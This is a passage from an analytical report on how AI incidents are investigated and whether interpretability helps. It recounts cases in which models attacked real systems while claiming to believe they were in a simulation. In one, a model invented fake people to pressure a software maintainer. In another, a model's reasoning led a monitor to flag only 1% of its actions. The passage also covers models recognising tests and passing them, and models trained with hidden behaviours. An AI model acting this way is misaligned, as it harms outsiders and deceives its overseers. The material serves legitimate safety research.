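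### Why Anthropic withdrew its July account

Anthropic first described three of the incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It considered them closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have attacked real targets that they believed were part of a simulation.

In September Anthropic withdrew that account. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It had hurried to disclose the incidents. Anthropic now thought the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, by continuing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

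The change matters for fixing the model. If a model honestly mistakes the internet for a simulation, clearer signs that it is on the real internet should stop it. If it decides it is in a simulation because that lets it continue, it may explain those signs away too.

### What the written reasoning showed

Anthropic's main method was to read each model's actions alongside its chain of thought. Mythos 5 usually described the internet as simulated and interpreted contrary evidence to fit that view. When security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise. It once wrote that a website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but at the next step it concluded that the internet was simulated.

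To check this reasoning, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had treated only about 1% that way, attributed 72% to the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

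Anthropic had asked the copies directly, whereas nobody had asked Mythos 5 during the incident. But the gap is just as wide if one leaves out the results on which the model took no view:

1 / (1 + 72) ≈ 1.4%

The copies also lacked the context, which gave Mythos 5 some reason to expect a simulation. Its target was fictional, and its instructions ruled out internet access. Suppose that the model started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that each new result was three times as likely on the real internet. After one result the odds would still be 33 to 1, and calling the internet simulated would be reasonable. After five independent results they would be

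99 / 3⁵ = 99 / 243 ≈ 0.4

or about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the real internet. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. The context can excuse how it read the first few results, but not its failure to change its mind.

### What questions and replays showed

Anthropic questioned a model about the incident by cutting the transcript off at a chosen point, inserting a question from a person and recording the answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that it might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged that risk. This suggests that Mythos 5 went ahead while it could still recognise the risk and later stopped recognising it.

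The answers depended on how Anthropic phrased the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question described the answer as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. An answer to an inserted question may also be a new judgement rather than a report of what drove the earlier actions.

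Replaying the incident from an edited transcript avoids this problem because it does not rely on the model's account of itself. With signs of a real system added at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the model wrote that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, compared with about 11% without them. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. It abandoned its original route only when the results included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

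A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the decision, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity gave it a kind of momentum. The replays began partway through the incident, which is a weakness because the misconduct already in the transcript could have encouraged more.

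Opus 4.7 went wrong by assuming that it had permission to enter a real company's system, and Anthropic could learn this from questions and replays, without examining the model's activations. When questioned, the model said 89% of the time that its target was a real company and 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the company's system. It touched the system in about two-thirds of replays, and adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference to that rate. A notice on the system prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

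### What the two interpretability tools found

Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for differences between what Mythos 5 wrote and what its activations represented. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns a model's activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The other, the template lens, compares an activation from the incident with the average activation just before a given word, such as "perhaps", in a large collection of text. A close match suggests that the model was representing something related to that word, even if it wrote something else.

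The sentences where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated contained no words such as "probably" or "perhaps". The template lens still showed raised signals for such words at 11.6% of positions in those sentences, compared with 8.2% in matched comparison text.

The autoencoder's descriptions gave a similar hint. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated while taking 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder's description included some sign that the surroundings were real. In one case the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, but the autoencoder's description was of a real one.

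Anthropic called these results inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder can produce descriptions that do not reflect the activations, and single-word scores are hard to interpret. Uncertainty about whether a plan will work might also produce a signal for "perhaps", and the difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small.

The assessment does not report how often the autoencoder would give the same signal in a test that really was simulated, so the 44 actions are hard to judge. If it did so 15% of the time, 19% would mean little. The word "real" is also ambiguous, since a description of a "real" payment page might mean only that the page had loaded properly. Even an accurate description would not establish what the model believed, because activations can represent a possibility that the model has considered and rejected.

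Anthropic also applied the autoencoder to the model's answers to questions. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) that called the model's actions harmless and its surroundings simulated, the tool repeatedly described the model as making excuses, for instance as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic pointed out that the tool may just have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

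For the internal research model, the autoencoder found no hidden belief that the internet was real. It found signs of excuse-making in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would never attack a real target and then carried on. It found none when the model accepted that its target was real and stopped. But if that comparison covered only the 15 answers to the same question after which the model stopped, finding none would be unsurprising. Even if the signal were equally common in both groups, the chance of seeing none would be

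(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48

Barez and colleagues would expect a mechanistic study to test causes as well. Anthropic could suppress the signal that the internet is real and see whether Mythos 5 acts differently. The assessment reports only readings of the activations, so it does not explain the mechanism that led the model to publish the package.

Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Its July account shows the danger of relying on them alone. The replays and the test with separate copies give the best evidence for the September account. The interpretability results are consistent with that account but add little further evidence.

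### Which remedies depended on interpretability

Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. It announced better isolation, monitoring and rules for outside test builders on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), nine days before it published any of the interpretability results.

| Remedy | Evidence behind it |
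|---|---|
| Isolate test environments and set requirements for outside partners | The configuration error |
| Halt a run when a model probes its boundaries or unexpectedly reaches the internet | Records of what the models did |
| Test new models on impossible tasks with mixed signs of simulation | Transcripts of the incidents |
| Make later reviews of transcripts harder to mislead | A comparison of the monitor's results with and without the chain of thought |
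| Remove flawed training tasks and reward models for stopping | Training records and a comparison of differently trained versions |

None of this evidence came from the autoencoder or the template lens. Anthropic could learn a lot without them, as its work on monitoring shows. An AI monitor that reviewed transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic needed to correct this fault in the monitor whether or not Mythos 5 believed its own reasoning.

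Anthropic searched the model's training for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. Milder forms appeared in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, often when the model argued that nobody would check whether it had broken a rule. These forms did not become more common during training, which suggests that the training did not directly reward them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by writing that its surroundings were simulated. The surroundings were in fact simulated, and Anthropic thinks this experience may have inclined its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

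One decision probably made Mythos 5 worse. Anthropic had trained a version on tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded it only for accepting failure. It instead released a version trained without these tasks, because its employees found that version much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. It later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the copy's average score fell from 5.2 to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

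Like Airbus after Flight 72, Anthropic could block the harm without knowing the root cause, but its change to training is harder to check than Airbus's new algorithm for sensor readings. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Of two newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Both took these actions only after concluding, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the test cannot show whether they would use the same belief to excuse harmful actions on the real internet.

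Knowing more clearly what Mythos 5 believed could have helped Anthropic decide how to train it. If the model sincerely believed it was not on the real internet, Anthropic could teach it to weigh evidence better. If it recognised the real internet but wrote that it was somewhere else, rewarding sensible-looking reasoning might only teach it to write better excuses. Rewarding a model for giving up on an impossible task is useful in either case, because it changes what the model does when it is stuck.

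### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

UK AISI had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%).

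In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic called the model's behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. Like the officials who suspended Cruise and Waymo, the team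 acted before anyone could explain the behaviour.

In August, UK AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real. It returned to the question in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and a longer technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The technical report describes replays that began from a summary of the model's earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in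 three of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited a file in the project written for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12% of its answers, it treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation. The researchers found no equally bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was real. Random errors would probably have gone both ways, so this is good evidence that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. They found it by reading what the models wrote and counting the arguments.

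They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The newer models look far safer in this test than in Anthropic's simulation, where about a third of their runs included a severely harmful action. Anthropic counted a wider range of conduct and used an automated tester that tried to provoke it, so neither rate predicts how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

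The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement could therefore come from better behaviour or from better recognition of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. An interpretability tool that could reliably detect and suppress this recognition would help to distinguish the two explanations.

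### What the outside investigators could not see

AISI had the models' full chains of thought, and a few of its researchers could read the unredacted transcripts, but it did not have detailed information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but had only indirect evidence. Unlike an outsider with only the transcripts, Anthropic could check its training records, which showed that the milder forms of biased reasoning had not increased, and could train another version for comparison.

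Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote that they could not verify the chains of thought and answers they relied on, because these came from the models they were investigating. Yet they said they could not have understood the incident at all without the chains of thought. Access to activations would have given them evidence that did not depend on the model's own account. Anthropic had that access and still could not settle what Mythos 5 believed.

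METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents independently. Anthropic promised it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement ran for eight weeks from about early September, and the two could agree to extend it. METR had not published its findings by early December 2026. AISI was also giving METR its transcripts for a separate review.

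Giving reviewers access to evidence does not guarantee that the public will see it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. A month earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's own report.

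## What the cases have in common and what they imply for interpretability research

In most of these cases, people stopped a system before anyone could explain its failure, but they needed to know more before they repaired it or let it run again.

| Party | What it had to decide | How soon | Explanation it used | Would a mechanism explanation have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How to keep the failure from recurring | Days for a stopgap, months for a lasting repair | Mechanism for Airbus and Boeing; mostly records for OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes for AECL, whose switch repair left the Therac-25's programming errors in place; probably not for Anthropic's main remedy, isolating its tests |
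| Regulator, suspending | Whether to stop the system | One day for China and the 737 MAX, three weeks for California and Cruise | Records, or a likeness between accidents | No |
| Regulator, restoring | Whether to let the system return | At least 20 months for the 737 MAX | Mechanism, plus tests of pilots and other systems | Yes for the 737 MAX; unknown for Waymo on California's freeways |
| Insurer | Whom to pay and what to charge | After a claim and at each renewal | Records and failure rates | Rarely, except to recover money from a manufacturer or decide whether many errors share a cause |
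| Court | Whether the company must pay | About six years after the crash, for both Toyota and Tesla | Design choices, and for Toyota a possible mechanism | No for Tesla; for Toyota, a log would have helped more |
| Victim | Whether to settle, sue or appeal | Within 11 days for Elaine Herzberg's family, years for the Austrian phone customer | Video, records or stated reasons | Seldom; the phone customer needed the rule applied to her, and UnitedHealth's patients needed a workable appeal |
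| User | Whether to rely on the next output | Seconds to hours | Past accuracy, sometimes with an image of what the model relied on | Not clearly; such images did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model |

Regulators needed less evidence to suspend a system than to restore it because suspending a safe system usually does less harm than leaving an unsafe one in use. Knowing the mechanism did not make the FAA act faster. It understood MCAS before the second crash but grounded the 737 MAX two days after China did.

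### How people responded to thousands of other incidents

These cases are unusual because investigators, courts and companies published so much about them. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of incident records with less detail about each. They used a language model to extract and classify the responses described in 9,705 media reports, one for each entry in three incident databases. The model found no response or no AI incident for 2,803 entries. Among the 6,893 it classified, the share with each type of response varied by database.

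| Response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or lawmakers | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1% to 42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Compensation, or limits on sales | 12.6% to 15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3% to 4.4% |

Legal and official action is therefore at least as common in these reports as investigation. But the figures don't identify what kind of explanation anyone used, because "investigation" covers anything from a root-cause analysis to a management review. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that companies rarely publish their engineering fixes, so news coverage overstates the share of lawsuits and fines. An article written soon after an incident also can't include an explanation that comes out a year later.

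One of their examples follows the same order as the aviation and robotaxi cases. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority immediately restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data and opened an investigation. It gave OpenAI 20 days to report the steps it had taken. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several of the violations and resumed the service that spring, while the investigation continued.

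Reporting rules also allow this order. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. On the European Commission's draft form, companies initially report what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive root cause in the final report.

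The public may never see that explanation. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose founder had hoped that developers would learn from one another's failures as airlines do. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses from the companies responsible. Only five were official statements of the kind the editors wanted, and none contained enough technical detail for another developer to learn from. Herzberg's death was an exception because federal investigators had published their findings. A researcher used these and other reports to identify 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the organisation's culture.

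Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies respond more fully to organisations than to individuals. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused users, but opened a formal investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. The database depends on what journalists cover and volunteers submit, so these patterns may not hold elsewhere. Still, they suggest that victims often get no explanation of the mechanism because no one with access to the system is required to give them one.

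### What laboratory tests show about repair

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that interpretability will help developers repair AI models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he compared the tools he hoped for to a medical scan. A doctor uses an MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug, and scans the patient again to see whether the drug is working. A developer could examine a model in the same way before and after changing its training.

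Researchers at OpenAI came fairly close to this in a laboratory. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 bad answers in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. The model then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When a user asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

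To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a theme that people can recognise. They measured how much each of 2.1 million features had changed:

Δᵢ = (average activity of feature i after the bad training) − (average activity before)

They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active and tested whether each one affected behaviour. For this they used "steering", which adds a feature's direction dᵢ to the activations h with a chosen strength s:

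h′ = h + s × dᵢ

If a feature contributes to the bad behaviour, a positive s should make the original model misbehave and a negative s should make the retrained model behave better. The researchers selected the ten features with the strongest effects. The strongest of these responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that the bad advice strengthened the imitation. Their account meets the standard that Barez and colleagues set for mechanistic work, because they tested causes. It is still incomplete, because they did not trace how the features interact to produce an answer.

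The researchers repaired the model without any of this. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice cut the rate to 0.5%, but the model repaired that way remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. A developer who tested only for general bad behaviour could think both models were equally well repaired.

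The features were more useful as a warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active once 5% of the examples were bad, though their ordinary tests still found no misaligned answers. Those answers appeared only when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. A developer watching this feature could have cleaned the data before the misaligned answers appeared.

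Wang and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, they could reproduce it at will, and the extra training had been brief. Another concern is that a feature selected because it was active in misaligned models might be a symptom of the damage rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this concern by identifying the persona directions before training any misaligned model, then intervening on them and comparing the effects with those of random directions. The results support the idea that the bad training draws on something already present in the model.

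Finding the relevant features can still take a lot of sorting. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment and concerned things like conversation structure. But the same meaningful groups of features recurred in every model studied. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions grew stronger, while features for refusals and empathetic language grew weaker.

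### When investigators do not know what to look for

Anthropic made the task harder in a 2025 exercise that Amodei describes. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong with it. Several succeeded, and some found interpretability tools useful. But the exercise involved only one model, and the teams knew it had a flaw.

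Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Some versions learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations. The researchers then trained all of them not to admit to it. An AI investigator used various tools to question each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right, and it repeated each investigation 16 times.

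Using only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. With this tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings of plain text, and the suspect model continued them outside its usual role as an assistant. Interpretability tools helped with the easiest group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For the models that had learned from sample conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders, which had worked well for OpenAI, gave little benefit with any group. A tool meant to steer the models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

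Part of the problem was the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence or failed to form a guess from good evidence. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools. Developers had also planted all of these behaviours, and a tendency that emerges during ordinary training might leave different traces. But the investigator had the same limits whichever tool it used, so the comparison is still fair in that important respect, and the tools that worked from the outside did better.

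After an incident, the developer is closer to OpenAI's position than to the AuditBench investigator's, because it knows what the model did and can often reproduce it. This helps the developer use interpretability to repair the model, but it also helps with simpler methods, such as replaying the incident with one detail changed.

### The dispute over mechanistic research

Critics think interpretability researchers have had enough time to show that their work is useful. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that more than a decade of attempts to explain models from the bottom up, by finding the neurons and circuits responsible for each task, had produced almost no practical returns.

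Their evidence is that several methods that looked promising failed closer tests. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to affect a model's output. In a 2020 paper, some maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values, so those maps could not have been showing what the model had learned. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to a different kind when researchers switched to another set of texts. Google DeepMind spent months tracing how its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did a single task, and the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

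Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a good short explanation exists. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller program should be able to do the same job. A summary must leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued similarly in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians, engineers would have solved that problem long ago.

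This is a strong argument against trying to summarise a whole model, but an accident investigator only needs to find out what led to the output in one unusual case. She could explain why a network mistook a cyclist's jacket for road markings without explaining everything else it recognises. The difficulty returns when the developer claims to have fixed the fault, because that is a claim about cases nobody has tested.

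Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but at a higher level. They favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and changes behaviour by adjusting those patterns, as steering does. They compare it to meteorology, which predicts the weather without following every molecule.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a related conclusion about its own work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why the team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. It came to regret using this measure, because nobody could say how much accuracy was enough or what it would make possible. When the team tried practical tasks instead, it found that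 classifiers built on the autoencoders' features mostly did not cope better with unfamiliar data, although it had predicted that they would.

The team still considers sparse autoencoders good for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already have a specific question, it recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and trying more complicated ones only if those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The team's turn to practical aims damages the hopes of 2025 more than outside criticism does, because these researchers had strong reasons to want the ambitious programme to succeed.

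Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He nevertheless expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, so its record up to 2025 does not refute his prediction.

### Whether a licensing authority needs to see inside

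Amodei's case for licensing starts with uses where a few mistakes could do great harm. Companies avoid AI in many of these because nobody can say how badly a model might behave, and he thinks interpretability could help set limits on possible errors. Ladkin had a similar worry in 2017 about a network that passed a million tests.

Regulators in these cases usually set limits without needing a study of a network's internals. California barred Waymo from freeways, EASA prohibited some precision approaches, and the FDA cleared a sepsis alarm whose documents named the patients it had not been validated for. Amodei wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not ask governments to require studies of internals, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify what companies should do.

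Tests are a poor basis for a licence if a model can recognise them. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. According to DeepMind's team, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction linked to this awareness. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%.

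This is the best example so far of an interpretability method changing the evidence for a release decision. The method was simple, and the researchers understood only part of what was happening inside the model. The new figure also needs some caution, because interfering with activations could itself cause bad behaviour, and DeepMind's team regards ruling this out as a core difficulty. But an authority that saw only the original 0% figure would have been badly misinformed.

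An authority would also need to check the developer's tools. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model plainly thinks "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly in the laboratory and still miss a model that lies more carefully. A licence based on it would be no safer to rely on than AECL's unproven assurances about the Therac-25.

### What courts and refused applicants would gain

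The strongest argument for requiring explanations in court is Grozdanovski's claim that a trial cannot be fair without an explanation of the system. But juries decided against Toyota and Tesla without a complete account, and simpler disputes need even less. Popchanovska and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. Knowing why the language model invented the policy would not have helped either side, because the airline had published the chatbot's answer on its own website.

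Interpretability could matter more in deciding what a careful developer should have done. If a cheap and reliable scan would have revealed a fault, a claimant could argue that it was careless to release the model without running it. That argument is weak while the tools are as uneven as AuditBench found them to be. The argument could also discourage companies from scanning their models, because a scan that finds a problem creates a record that a claimant may later obtain.

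Amodei's main example for people challenging a decision is a mortgage application. He writes that the law requires lenders to be able to explain these decisions, so the opacity of AI models is "literally a legal blocker" to using them. This is an argument for letting lenders adopt a more powerful model, and the applicant benefits only if that model treats her better than a simple one would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since Amodei says the company will try to sell interpretability to industries that value explanations.

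The Austrian phone customer's case suggests that the legal barrier is lower than Amodei implies, at least in Europe, because the Court of Justice thought a counterfactual explanation might be enough. An interpretability tool might go further and supply the rule behind a decision, which Vredenburgh thinks people are owed. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases applies here, because a short summary would probably describe the typical borrower best. Someone with an odd employment history, who has the most reason to question the model, could receive an explanation that is accurate for most people but wrong for her.

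### Written code, learned networks and agents that can deceive

Mechanism explanations succeeded most clearly for the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX, systems whose rules people had written. Amodei contrasts such software with generative AI, which he says is "grown" more than built. The two cases are good evidence that a developer benefits from knowing the mechanism, but they do little to show that interpretability research can provide that knowledge. Engineers learned the exact rule each machine followed by reading its code, whereas a feature such as the toxic persona is a partial description that researchers have inferred from experiments.

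Uber's software was partly written and partly learned, so the company could repair the written rules without explaining the labelling errors. Developers will be less able to do this as networks make more of a system's decisions, because there will be fewer written rules to repair. Waymo's difficulty with closed lanes may be an early example, if its cars are failing to recognise the closures.

Records become less reliable with AI agents, as the falsified transcripts at OpenAI showed. In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception by a model in a truly real-world setting. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown agents planning how to fool a checker while breaking into another company's systems.

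Aviation is a weaker guide to such cases because an agent, unlike an aircraft's computers, may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Logs that the agent cannot alter would protect the record of what it did, but they would not show whether an agent that behaves well in a test will also behave well outside it.

### Finding dangerous behaviour before an incident

Advocates of interpretability can object that all these cases begin too late, because repair, licensing, liability and contestability mostly concern what people do once a system has failed or when someone else is about to make a decision about it. Amodei mainly hopes that a developer could scan a model before releasing it and find tendencies to lie or seek power that nobody has yet seen in its behaviour. If the scan works, the developer removes the problem and there is no accident to study, so a collection of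 accidents will understate the value of interpretability.

He thinks behavioural tests are least trustworthy for exactly these tendencies. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists: the answers may reveal something, but nobody should depend on them. Tests also miss behaviour that is merely rare. Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million, and its developer tests 10,000 conversations. The chance of seeing the behaviour even once is

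1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

A behaviour that occurs in one in a million conversations will occur about 100 times a day if the public has 100 million conversations with the model every day. With a tool that detected the underlying tendency in ordinary conversations, researchers could find it without waiting for the behaviour to occur. Something like this happened with OpenAI's toxic persona feature, which became more active before the tests found any bad answers.

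The evidence for this use is mixed. OpenAI's researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for, and Anthropic knew that Sonnet 4.5 was recognising when it was being tested. AuditBench is closer to a search for an unknown danger, and in it the interpretability tools helped least with the models whose behaviour was hardest to uncover. A tendency that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears might also leave no trace in ordinary conversations.

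Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In September 2026, the company's tools still gave inconclusive evidence about what Mythos 5 had believed during a break-in. Determining what a model believed at a particular moment is in one way harder than detecting a problem, but Anthropic already knew about the break-in and exactly where to look.

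Nanda has a more modest goal for interpretability. When a model does something alarming, he wants it to "tell us, should we be concerned or not". He sees it as one of several methods that together give more confidence in a system. A scan used this way could be valuable even if it missed many problems, as long as it caught some that other tests did not. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar benefit from Petri, an automated tool that tests only behaviour. Its transcripts lowered the investigator's overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, but with them the investigator identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 when it had only ordinary chat.
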